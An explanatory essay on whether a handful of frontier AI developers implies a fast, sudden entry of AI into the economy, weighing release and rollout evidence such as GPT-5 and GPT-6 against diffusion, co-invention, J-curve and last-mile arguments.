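# Does AI development by a handful of companies imply a fast, sudden entry into the economy?

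## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Training one takes more computing power and specialist staff than most organisations can pay for. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work and are called frontier developers. Their customers usually send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a partner, and seldom have their own copy of the model. The main exceptions are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

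Some people predict that advanced AI will enter the whole economy quickly and all at once, because a handful of companies build the most capable AI and a single release can serve everyone. The prediction rests on four premises.

1. Few companies develop frontier models.
2. Those companies can reach every user at once.
3. They will want to.
4. Users will take the models up at once.

Only the opening premise is about the number of developers. The claim about reach rests on software and the internet, and it would also hold if a hundred companies trained frontier models. With few developers, the best available tool changes for everybody on the day one company opens access to a better one, whereas a hundred developers of unequal skill would spread the same improvement over many smaller steps.

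A developer may not want to reach everyone, because it lacks the computers to serve the whole market, worries about misuse, or can earn more by keeping a model to itself for a while. The premise about users is ambiguous, because "taking up" a model can mean opening an account or handing over half of a firm's work. The conclusion about the economy follows only if users hand over work.

### Which kind of concentration

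People who call AI "concentrated" may mean different things. Matthew Barnett's online forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024) separates three dimensions. Concentration of development is the degree to which a few actors produce the leading models, whether measured by computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Concentration of service provision concerns who hosts the models and sells access to them. A single developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. Concentration of control concerns who decides what the systems do, and ranges from a single government commanding all of them to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

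Development, service provision and control can each be concentrated without the others. In October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that service provision was too, but control still looked diffuse.

The prediction of fast, sudden entry starts from concentrated development. It also assumes, less openly, that control is dispersed, since users must find work for the model to do. A commenter under Barnett's post doubted that anyone could count on this combination. The commenter argued that the dimensions form a chain of dependence, so whoever dominates development or hosting can cut off everyone else during a takeoff, the period in which AI's abilities or effects climb steeply. Barnett replied that Amazon has final control over the servers it rents out but gives renters wide discretion, because it depends on their payments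 and cannot use all the servers itself. He conceded that observers might still misjudge who was really in control. Barnett and the commenter disagree about how much a developer would lose by cutting off users, a commercial and legal question that can't be answered by counting developers.

### From a trained model to an economic effect

At first, a new frontier model exists only inside the developer's company, where staff test it and use it for their own work. The release is the moment when the developer lets people outside the company use the model, fully or in stages. The release delay is the time between the model being ready for use inside the company and its general release. When the model is released, nothing has changed yet at, for example, an accounting firm with forty employees.

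Some months later a software company builds the model into a bookkeeping package that can read bank feeds and fill in tax forms. The partners of the accounting firm buy it, and the firm now counts towards adoption, the share of firms or people that use a technology at all. At first the staff let the package only draft letters to clients, and then they let it match invoices to payments. After checking its work for a tax season, they let it prepare whole returns for an accountant to sign. These steps increase the firm's depth of use, which is how much of an adopter's work the technology does. The economic effect comes last, when the firm serves more clients with the same forty people, cuts its fees, or reduces its staff to thirty. National statistics will show this effect only after thousands of firms have made similar changes. Diffusion is the whole process by which a technology spreads and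 people reorganise work around it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, similarly divides the sequence into invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (making products from those methods), adoption and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these terms to legal work. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is law firms taking up the tool in large numbers.

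The stages also call for different evidence. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan matches methods with benchmarks (standardised tests of a model) and products with "uplift studies", which test how much a tool helps professionals in realistic work. Surveys capture early adoption, and economic indicators capture how organisations later adapt. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about the first stage, and we may learn very little from it about our accounting firm.

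Adoption and depth of use can differ widely. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most did so rarely, and the technology was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Both figures are old by now, but the gap between them still shows why the number of users should not be read as a measure of economic weight.

Even a company eager to use AI may not automate some tasks, because setting up the model can cost more than it saves. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes a bank that wants its own chatbot and must first pay to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular use. Renting computers by the hour avoids the fixed cost of buying them, but not the cost of fine-tuning, which the bank may never earn back if only a few customers use the chatbot. Similarly, an accounting firm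 that handles five shipping companies a year might leave those accounts to people, even though a model would do each one more cheaply once set up.

### General-purpose technologies and the S-curve

Economists call an invention that matters to nearly every industry a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the category in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as likely examples. By their definition, many sectors use such a technology as an input, it has room for technical improvement, and it raises the productivity of research and development in the sectors that use it. They call this last trait innovational complementarity. It matters for the question of speed because part of the technology's value lies in inventions that its users have yet to make when they first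 get access.

The usual picture of how a technology spreads is an S-shaped curve: few users at first, then a rapid climb, then a levelling off. Its classic study concerns maize. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, state by state and district by district. The logistic formula is

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

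where P(t) is the share at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve flattens out. The slope b governs how steeply the share rises, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, which fixes its origin.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) shows that the share climbs from 12 to 88 percent in four years with a slope of 1, and in eight years with a slope of 0.5. He defined the origin as the year an area reached 10 percent, which was 1936 in parts of Iowa but after 1948 in parts of Alabama. Ceilings also differed. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids on nearly all its maize land, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had settled at 30 to 60 percent because the seed was profitable there only on better or irrigated land.

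The origins and slopes of the adoption curves had different causes. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets, so Alabama started late mostly because of suppliers. Once seed was on sale, supply seldom held farmers back. Differences in slope were "largely demand phenomena", and Griliches attributed much of the variation to the profit farmers could expect from switching. An AI model that everyone can reach over the internet removes most of the differences in start dates, but how steep the curve will be after that remains an open question.

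Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, give two standard explanations for why adoption follows an S-curve. The first is that users value the product differently. If those values follow a bell curve and the price holds steady or falls, a few enthusiasts buy early, the large middle group follows, and the reluctant buy last. The second works even if all users are alike. People learn about the product from neighbours who already have it, so news spreads faster as more people adopt, then slows when few are left to hear it. Hall and Khan add that a potential adopter is really choosing whether to adopt now or later. Because much of the cost of switching can't be recovered, it can be worth waiting for more information.

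The curve shows how many people adopt a technology but little about how much they use it. In Griliches' Iowa data, almost no farmer planted all his maize land with hybrids on the first try. Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito compiled records of about 115 technologies in over 150 countries for *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), and found that the logistic pattern fails once one measures intensity of use as well. So a steep S-curve for AI subscriptions would not show that AI's economic effect follows the same path.

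### Fast, sudden and early

AI's entry into the economy is early if it happens soon by the calendar. It is fast if little time passes between release and a large economic effect. It is sudden if that effect arrives in a jump, with little build-up.

Imagine a country in which AI ends up doing 60 percent of all bookkeeping. Suppose developers release a good enough model at the start of January 2027, and the share then rises by five percentage points a month until December. This entry is early and fast, but it is also smooth, because anyone who plotted the figures from January to April could have predicted the rest of the year. Now suppose no model is good enough until 2040, the share stays around 2 percent for years, and it reaches 60 percent within weeks of the release. This entry is late and sudden (and also fast, since speed is measured from release). An entry can also be both slow and sudden.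 If a capable model comes out in 2027 but the tax authority refuses AI-prepared accounts until 2036, firms may spend nine years getting ready and then switch in the same month.

Writers on AI have for years confused "slow" with "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people say "slow" when they mean smooth, although a smooth takeoff might finish sooner than an abrupt one. In the best-known definition, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though doubling in four years would be very fast growth by any ordinary standard.

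A well-known forecast is that slow uptake of AI will be followed by a jump. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts a "sonic boom" in the commercial use of AI. Firms had to do long, tedious work rebuilding their workflows to get value from the models of the time. A drop-in worker is an AI system that can take over a job as a new employee would. It would be far easier to use because the firm would not have to rebuild its processes. If such a system arrives before firms have finished integrating its predecessors, much of the value of several generations of models could appear together. Aschenbrenner expected systems of this kind by about 2027, about three years after the series appeared. He hedged, calling the jump plausible and "somewhat discontinuous". If this mechanism is right, slow uptake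 of today's models is not evidence against a later jump, because the jump depends on firms not yet having captured much of those models' value.

### Three positions

The view closest to the original prediction is that a few developers can make a very capable model available to everyone at once, so the economic effect will come as a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that adopters set the pace, and they argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter, that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic impact. A third position accepts that the few developers have this power but draws the opposite conclusion, because companies that can give everyone a model on one day can just as easily withhold it, ration it or keep it for themselves.

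## The case that few developers means a sudden arrival

The argument starts with the low cost of supplying a model once it exists. A frontier developer pays for training once, before it has sold anything. After that, it can copy the model as a file, and each extra customer costs it only the computer time their requests use. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, to $0.20 for every million tokens customers sent and $1.20 for every million the model wrote. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. At that price, an accounting firm could have the model read a 10,000-word client file for about a quarter of a cent. A developer can keep adding customers as long as it has spare computers, without having to build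 a new unit for each sale as a manufacturer of electric motors does.

The channels to those customers already exist. Chat apps reach individuals, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活 in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Other companies' software can send requests to the model through a programming interface (API), so a bookkeeping package can improve without the bookkeeper visiting an AI company's website. Cloud platforms and office software reach large firms that already have contracts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, Microsoft added it to its Copilot assistants and Azure cloud service the same day, gse.kz (2025) reported. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) reported five million paid users of ChatGPT's business products at the time and listed Morgan Stanley, Lowe's and T-Mobile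 among the organisations using its AI.

A better model can therefore reach a bank's staff without the bank buying a machine or signing a new contract. If access were all that mattered, a finished model could be in use across the economy within days.

### A model switch for hundreds of millions of people

GPT-5 is a good test of this claim because OpenAI used it to replace older models in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users at the launch, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced that the new model would be the default for all signed-in users, replacing five older ones. Free users and most paying users would get it first, and Enterprise and education customers a week later. People had previously picked a model from a menu, but GPT-5 came with a router, software that chose between a quick model and a reasoning model based on the question. A reasoning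 model works through intermediate steps before answering, so it takes longer and costs more to run.

The switch to GPT-5 took more than a day. A writer at 9to5Mac (2025) had GPT-5 on an iPhone the next day but still had GPT-4o in the Mac and web versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rollout was running late and that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. In a message that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Altman said the router had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

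Still, people's habits changed within days. The daily share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and among Plus subscribers it rose from 7 to 24 percent. Willison took the low starting figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to pick a better model. Plus subscribers could have chosen a reasoning model before August, but many used one only once OpenAI's software chose it for them. This is the episode's best evidence for the argument from central distribution, that a developer can change what people use without first persuading them.

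But 93 percent of free users still did not use a reasoning model on a given day, and in December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and from subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said these users preferred ordinary chat. The router had also made free accounts more expensive to serve, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats its removal as a way to save money. Whatever the reason, OpenAI delivered the upgrade easily but then found that part of it wasn't worth providing to free users.

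Some users complained about losing GPT-4o, whose conversational style they liked, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates how attached users were to the model, but nearly everyone had moved to other models within six months.

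Businesses that had built something on the old model got more time. Firms are less willing to have someone else replace a model overnight when more of their work depends on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model in the API, where each customer's programmers decide which model their product calls. OpenAI told Business, Enterprise and education customers that they could keep using it until April inside custom assistants they had made. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar grace period for later versions. Enterprise workspaces move to the newest models automatically, but customers whose workflows rely on an older one can temporarily turn it back on.

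OpenAI did the same thing on a larger scale with GPT-6. It released the model to paying subscribers in September 2026 and extended it to every plan over two days in October, according to Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026). But paying users got a version called Sol and free users one called Luna, and administrators decided whether business users got the update at all, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026). The October update also left out Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for office work and programming. 三易生活 reported that these had about 35 million weekly users in September, or 3 percent of ChatGPT's total. People also do paid work in ordinary chat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI can reach far more people than have delegated a substantial part of their job to its products.

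### Why developers would hurry

For AI to arrive suddenly, a developer must want to reach everyone as well as be able to. One reason it might want to is that it has to pay for its data centres. In August 2025, Arbiterz's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5* put the projected spending of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft on AI infrastructure at nearly $400 billion for that fiscal year. Developers commit to such sums long before they know what they will earn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a data centre takes a year or two to build (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A finished model brings in no money from customers until the company releases it, and the bills fall due in the meantime.

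OpenAI has another reason to attract free users. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (2025), Doug, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and colleagues argued that OpenAI had designed the GPT-5 release for its 700 million free users, who could bring in money indirectly, for instance through advertising. Such a plan rewards a developer for reaching as many people as possible, though with a model that is cheap to run. In August 2026, a week after cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI made that model the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

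A developer that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a competitor that releases an equal one. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reported that on the day GPT-5 came out, Google overtook OpenAI in bets on which company would have the best model at the end of the month. When Google released its more powerful Gemini 3 models that November, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to get GPT-5.2 out, ITPro reported. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic, too, works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

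### The drop-in worker

Everyone might get access to a better model at nearly the same time because copies are cheap, distribution channels already exist and developers are eager to release it. But this doesn't explain why firms would hand over work to the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a drop-in worker was an early attempt to explain that.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or talked to colleagues. He expected developers to fix this by letting models take in very long inputs, so that a firm could give the model its files and message history at the start. Developers would also have to enable models to work on a task for longer. He estimated that models in 2024 could think coherently for some hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human effort,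 and that millions of tokens would correspond to several months. The model would also have to use a computer as people do, joining calls, sending email and working in ordinary software. A system with all of these abilities could take on a project and deliver the result weeks later.

The jump in economic effect comes from the cost of switching. Suppose 1,000 firms would gain from handing their bookkeeping to AI, with gains spread evenly between nothing and $100,000. A firm switches if its gain exceeds the cost of rebuilding its processes. If rebuilding costs $90,000, the 100 firms with the most to gain will switch. A drop-in AI worker that needs only an email account and the instructions a new junior employee would get might cut that cost to $20,000, giving 700 more firms a reason to switch at once. If the cost fell by $10,000 a year instead, the same 700 firms would switch at a rate of 100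 a year.

The argument works only if the cost of switching falls in one big step, which is doubtful. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's models had gone from about 15 percent to 65 or 70 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer use, in around 15 months. An ability that improves like this should lower the cost of switching gradually too. But Amodei also thought computer use had to reach a certain level of reliability before firms could depend on it. If an assistant fails one task in three, someone has to check all of its work, and the employer saves much of that person's wage only when the checking can stop. A smooth rise in test scores could therefore still produce an abrupt change in how useful the assistant is.

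Aschenbrenner limited the claim to jobs that people can do remotely. He allowed that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or society's choices could easily slow automation in medicine and law. But he thought that once AI could automate AI research, it would speed up its own improvement and soon remove the remaining technical bottlenecks.

### AI that clears its own path

A bolder argument holds that capable AI would in effect deploy itself. Its supporters accept that AI may need practice in real settings, that firms have to fit it into their routines, that managers are slow to trust it, and that the law may forbid some uses. Skilled people can already reduce each of these obstacles, but they are scarce and expensive. An AI as good as the best human experts would make their skills abundant.

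Suppose a developer wanted a forty-person accounting firm as a customer. The developer could send an AI consultant to study how the firm works and draw up a plan, free of charge. An AI accountant could then work there unpaid for a month, learning the job as a junior would, by watching the staff and asking questions. If the partners had doubts, an AI salesperson could address each one, and the partners would find it harder to refuse once a competitor had cut its fees. If professional rules stood in the way, AI lobbyists could try to get them changed. Human companies have done something similar. Uber expanded in defiance of local laws until it had so many customers that politicians struggled to stop it.

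AI workers would also have advantages that no human consultancy has. They could think much faster than people, many copies could work in parallel, and whatever one copy learned could pass to the others. The ten-thousandth accounting firm to adopt an AI assistant would therefore benefit from what earlier copies had learned from problems at other firms.

Some of this follows from the definition of the AI involved. If "capable" means at least as good as the best human scientists, salespeople and lobbyists, a system that couldn't overcome these obstacles wouldn't count as capable. The argument also includes no date for such a system and leaves out the weaker ones, good at some tasks and poor at others. Those will probably arrive earlier, and large companies and start-ups will take the trouble to fit them in because the savings are big enough. The fully capable AI would then enter an economy in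 which firms had already done much of the adapting. Aschenbrenner's jump depends on firms still having most of that work ahead of them.

People can also use skilled labour to put up obstacles. A professional association that wants to keep AI out of tax returns can hire lobbyists, including AI lobbyists if they are good and cheap. Supporters answer that the developers will have the technology first, so their opponents will always be catching up. This holds only if the developers keep their best systems to themselves for a while, which fits poorly with the expectation that they will hurry to sell them to everyone.

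### Patel and Amodei on hiring an AI

Patel used the comparison with employees to question whether slow adoption has much to do with the adopters. He told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning an excuse people make when a model can't do the work. An AI can read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. Employers also face adverse selection, because the applicants on the market may be the ones other firms didn't want to keep. A firm avoids that problem if it can "hire" another copy of a model it has already checked. Hiring people is much more trouble, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion in wages. Patel reasoned that firms would find AI easier to take on than a person if it could do the same work.

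Slow adoption today would then be a sign that the models aren't good enough, and a good enough model would spread quickly. Patel's experience fits this view. He had tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did a "seven-out-of-ten job", but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee, so he still hired people.

Amodei agreed that the models weren't yet at that level. But he insisted that diffusion is real, and said that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies, though "not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A developer can set it up with little effort, and the product itself should be no harder to use at a large company than at a start-up. Yet individual enthusiasts and young start-ups adopt such a product "many months" before a large food company does.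 There, the legal department has to approve the purchase, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set up access for all the staff. Senior managers, who are further from the technology, must decide that it is worth spending, say, $50 million, explain the decision to the people two levels below, and plan how to introduce the product to 3,000 developers. Some enterprises found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their own procurement process, but adoption still took time.

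None of these delays depends on whether the model can write software, which is a problem for Patel's comparison. Firms can hire people easily partly because they have been doing it for generations and have contracts, payroll and supervision ready. A manager can take on one programmer without asking the board, and can reverse the decision later. Opening a company's code to an AI system for 3,000 people at once is a much larger decision. The $50 trillion in wages shows how much human work is worth to employers, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they could replace it, since they built up that workforce over many decades.

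Suppose developers never released another model. Firms would soon stop finding new uses for AI if Patel is right that the real limit is what existing models can do, whereas use would keep growing for years if Amodei is right. A little evidence supports Amodei. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. But the models may have improved during those six months, and the figures may exclude people who stopped using ChatGPT.

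Patel and Amodei disagreed less than "diffusion is cope" suggests. Patel granted that there might be a slight slowdown, and Amodei was talking about delays of months or a few years. Amodei had a hunch that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, and could "stretch it to five", though he was sceptical of that. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic buys less computing power than it would need for $1 trillion of yearly revenue. Amodei explained that if it bought that much and its growth ran just one year late, it would go bankrupt. As the head of a company that sells AI, he has an incentive to make adoption sound quick, so his admission that even this product would not be "infinitely compelling" is more credible. He expected steep but smooth growth, which would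 make AI's entry into the economy fast but not sudden.

### Which steps need the developers to be few

We can test how much of the case depends on the number of developers by imagining a hundred frontier developers of equal size instead of a handful.

| Step in the argument | With a hundred equal developers |
|---|---|
| Copying a model costs little | Still true |
| One company can upgrade most users in a day | False if each serves its own customers, since a switch would reach about 1 percent of them |
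| Developers need to earn back what they spent | Still true, though each has fewer customers to earn it from |
| Rivals punish a developer that waits | More strongly true |
| A drop-in worker is easy to adopt | Still true |
| Capable AI clears its own path | Mostly true, though with less shared learning |

The number of developers matters most for the simultaneous upgrade, but even that depends mainly on who runs the service. If a hundred developers licensed their models to one dominant chat app, its owner could change everyone's model in a day. In Matthew Barnett's terms, a simultaneous upgrade needs concentrated service provision, which concentrated development leads to only while developers serve most users themselves.

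Having few developers might also make it easier to remove barriers to AI adoption. Lessons from one accounting firm are easiest to apply at another when both use the same provider and their contracts let it learn from their data. A large developer would also gain more from lobbying for looser rules than one of 100 small developers, which would pay for a campaign and share the benefit with 99 competitors. These advantages are modest, and they matter only if the AI is good enough to use them.

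Rivalry makes developers release sooner, but it also makes each release a smaller step. Suppose the best model gains 12 points a year on some scale of ability. A lone developer that releases once a year gives the public all 12 points in one day. Three evenly matched rivals that each release every three months, on staggered dates, raise the best available model's score by about one point a month. OpenAI's recent record looks more like the second pattern. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, it released versions numbered 5.1 to 5.6.

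A monopolist could produce the largest jump in what people have access to, but it would have the least reason to hurry, and it could earn more by selling to fewer customers at a higher price. The case for a sudden arrival requires so few developers that one release can change what most people use, but enough competition that none of them waits. Under those conditions, improvements tend to come out in small steps. The economy could still change suddenly if one of these improvements made models reliable enough for firms to stop checking their work, but that would depend on what the model could do and would be just as possible with many developers as with a few.

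## The case that adopters set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a developer can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people within days, but they deny that this speeds up economic change much. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Instant access removes one of many delays, so they think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest that it feels much faster because people used to have years to get ready. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to get cheaper, and meanwhile tried it at work or at a friend's house. People now have to decide whether to use a new AI capability as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not to.

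In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a separate speed limit for each stage between a new method and its economic effect. Researchers slow down invention when they crowd around popular ideas. Companies that make products have to close the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, since few people want an assistant that sometimes books the wrong flight. Users need time to change their habits and learn where a product goes wrong. Organisations and lawmakers may then have to redesign jobs or change rules, which can take the longest. Air traffic controllers, for example, still work with mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm from failing to modernise.

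Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, even if methods start to improve extremely fast, because the limits on the later stages would still apply. A startling new model is therefore not evidence against their view. They also told readers not to treat the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for it.

The limit on products is the least obvious, since general models let programmers build some applications, such as translation, with very little work. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through repetition, as better software could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But they had to practise on real roads, where safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing, and the process took more than two decades. Offices have a milder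 version of this problem. Much of what an accounting firm knows about its clients isn't written down, so a model can't learn it by reading, and privacy rules may stop the developer from using one firm's data to help another.

### Where mistakes are dangerous

Delays are longest where a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list they helped compile of about 50 cases in which institutions make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

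One reason for caution is that a complex model can fail in ways its makers don't notice. The American health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Caution may not explain the whole list of 50, though, because an agency loses little by keeping a simple formula that predicts nearly as well as a complex model.

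Doctors can also take up AI quickly for harmless tasks and slowly for serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both figures predate all of the current models.

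### What users have to invent

Long before language models, economists attributed such delays to the inventions that, in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, users still have to make. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, calls this work co-invention. Firms have to write software to connect the technology to their systems, train their staff and, above all, work out what to do differently. Our accounting firm must decide who is responsible for a tax return that a model prepared, what junior staff will do if they no longer enter data and, if it used to bill by the hour, how to charge for work that now takes minutes.

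Users pay for most of this. Bresnahan estimated that buyers of information technology spend roughly three to ten times as much as sellers on technical invention, such as designing and maintaining software. Inventing new ways of doing business costs three to ten times as much as all the technical work combined. On these figures, sellers bear about 1 to 6 percent of the total cost. Developers' share may be higher for AI, because they and their partners spend so much on research and data centres, but it would exceed users' share only if users spent far less than they did on computers.

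Bresnahan found that when a technology changes how a whole organisation works, early adopters typically struggle for about five years and later ones take perhaps another five to follow. Later adopters can copy what worked, hire people who did it elsewhere or pay a consultant who has learned from others' mistakes, so every firm has a reason to let others go first. Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein also found that when organisations moved to new kinds of computer systems in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the first to switch were those that could do so most cheaply, even if others had more to gain.

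Bresnahan found much lower co-invention costs for personal tools such as word processors. This may help explain why ChatGPT has so many more users than OpenAI's tools for delegating office work. A bookkeeper can start drafting letters with a chatbot without asking colleagues to change anything.

### A dip before the gain

Firms pay for co-invention before they earn anything from it, and national statistics record the cost more fully than the result. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts measured productivity. Statisticians count a computer as an investment, but when a firm's staff spend a year redesigning procedures, the statistics show the wages and lost sales and leave out the value of the new procedures. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. It is too high once the procedures raise output, because they were never counted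 among the firm's inputs. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

Suppose our forty-person accounting firm earns $6 million a year in fees. For two years, the firm moves four people from client work to rebuilding its procedures around an AI model, and fees fall 10 percent, to $5.4 million a year. In the third year, all forty serve clients again, and the new procedures let them do 15 percent more work than at the start.

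| Year | Staff serving clients | Fees | Fees per employee | Fees given up to build procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $6.0 million | $150,000 | None |
| 1 | 36 | $5.4 million | $135,000 | $0.6 million |
| 2 | 36 | $5.4 million | $135,000 | $0.6 million |
| 3 | 40 | $6.9 million | $172,500 | None |

Measured by fees alone, output per employee falls by 10 percent, then rises by 28 percent in a single year. If we also count the procedures, valued at the fees the firm gave up to build them, output stays at $6 million for two years and then grows by 15 percent. Even that 15 percent overstates the firm's productivity gain, because part of the extra $900,000 a year is a return on the $1.2 million it put into procedures that don't appear in its accounts.

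If one release led every firm to start rebuilding in the same month, and each took exactly two years, the national figures would jump in the third year too. Having few developers could then make AI's entry more sudden without making it faster. But some firms will wait to learn from others, and some will take longer to rebuild, so the jumps at individual firms would probably add up to a gradual rise in the national figures.

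Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. After they adjusted for such assets linked to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. They described the effects of AI as "small but growing". Their method depends on investors judging companies correctly, since misplaced enthusiasm also raises share prices. A dip in productivity also does not show that a gain will follow, because the same dip would appear if firms were wasting time on AI projects that never worked.

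### The last mile

Some firms may never start, like the bank that might not earn back the cost of fine-tuning its own chatbot. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking food quality. A camera and a computer-vision system (AI that analyses images) could do this instead, but would save only about $14,000 a year. The example comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) put the cost of such a system at $1.765 million for engineering, plus about $243,000 a year for maintenance. A company would need roughly 200 such bakers for the savings in wages to cover those costs over five years.

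Svanberg and colleagues searched the US government's database of occupations and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that computer vision might do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared it with what employers paid people to do the task. About 36 percent of jobs included at least one of these tasks, but only 8 percent included one that would be worth automating for the employer. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23 percent of the pay for all the vision tasks. Even if data and computing power were free and the engineering minimal, that share would be only 49 percent.

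The same study contains a good argument for central supply. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, 88 percent of the vision work would be worth automating, because thousands of firms would share a cost the bakery can't afford alone. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers would reach this scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. Firms may refuse to share the data needed for training, and a supplier has to win them over one by one.

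These estimates are out of date in an important way. They use 2022 wages, 2023 computing prices and an image model the size of one from 2014, which each firm would have to fine-tune. Today the bakery could send photographs to a general model with instructions in plain English. If the model were accurate enough without fine-tuning, the bakery would avoid most of the engineering cost, though someone would still have to take the pictures and throw out the bad flour. Svanberg and colleagues recognised that better general models could have this effect, but doubted they would replace specialised ones. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and argued that no AI developer would have the training data. The manufacturer may now be able to give a general model its catalogue along with the photograph.

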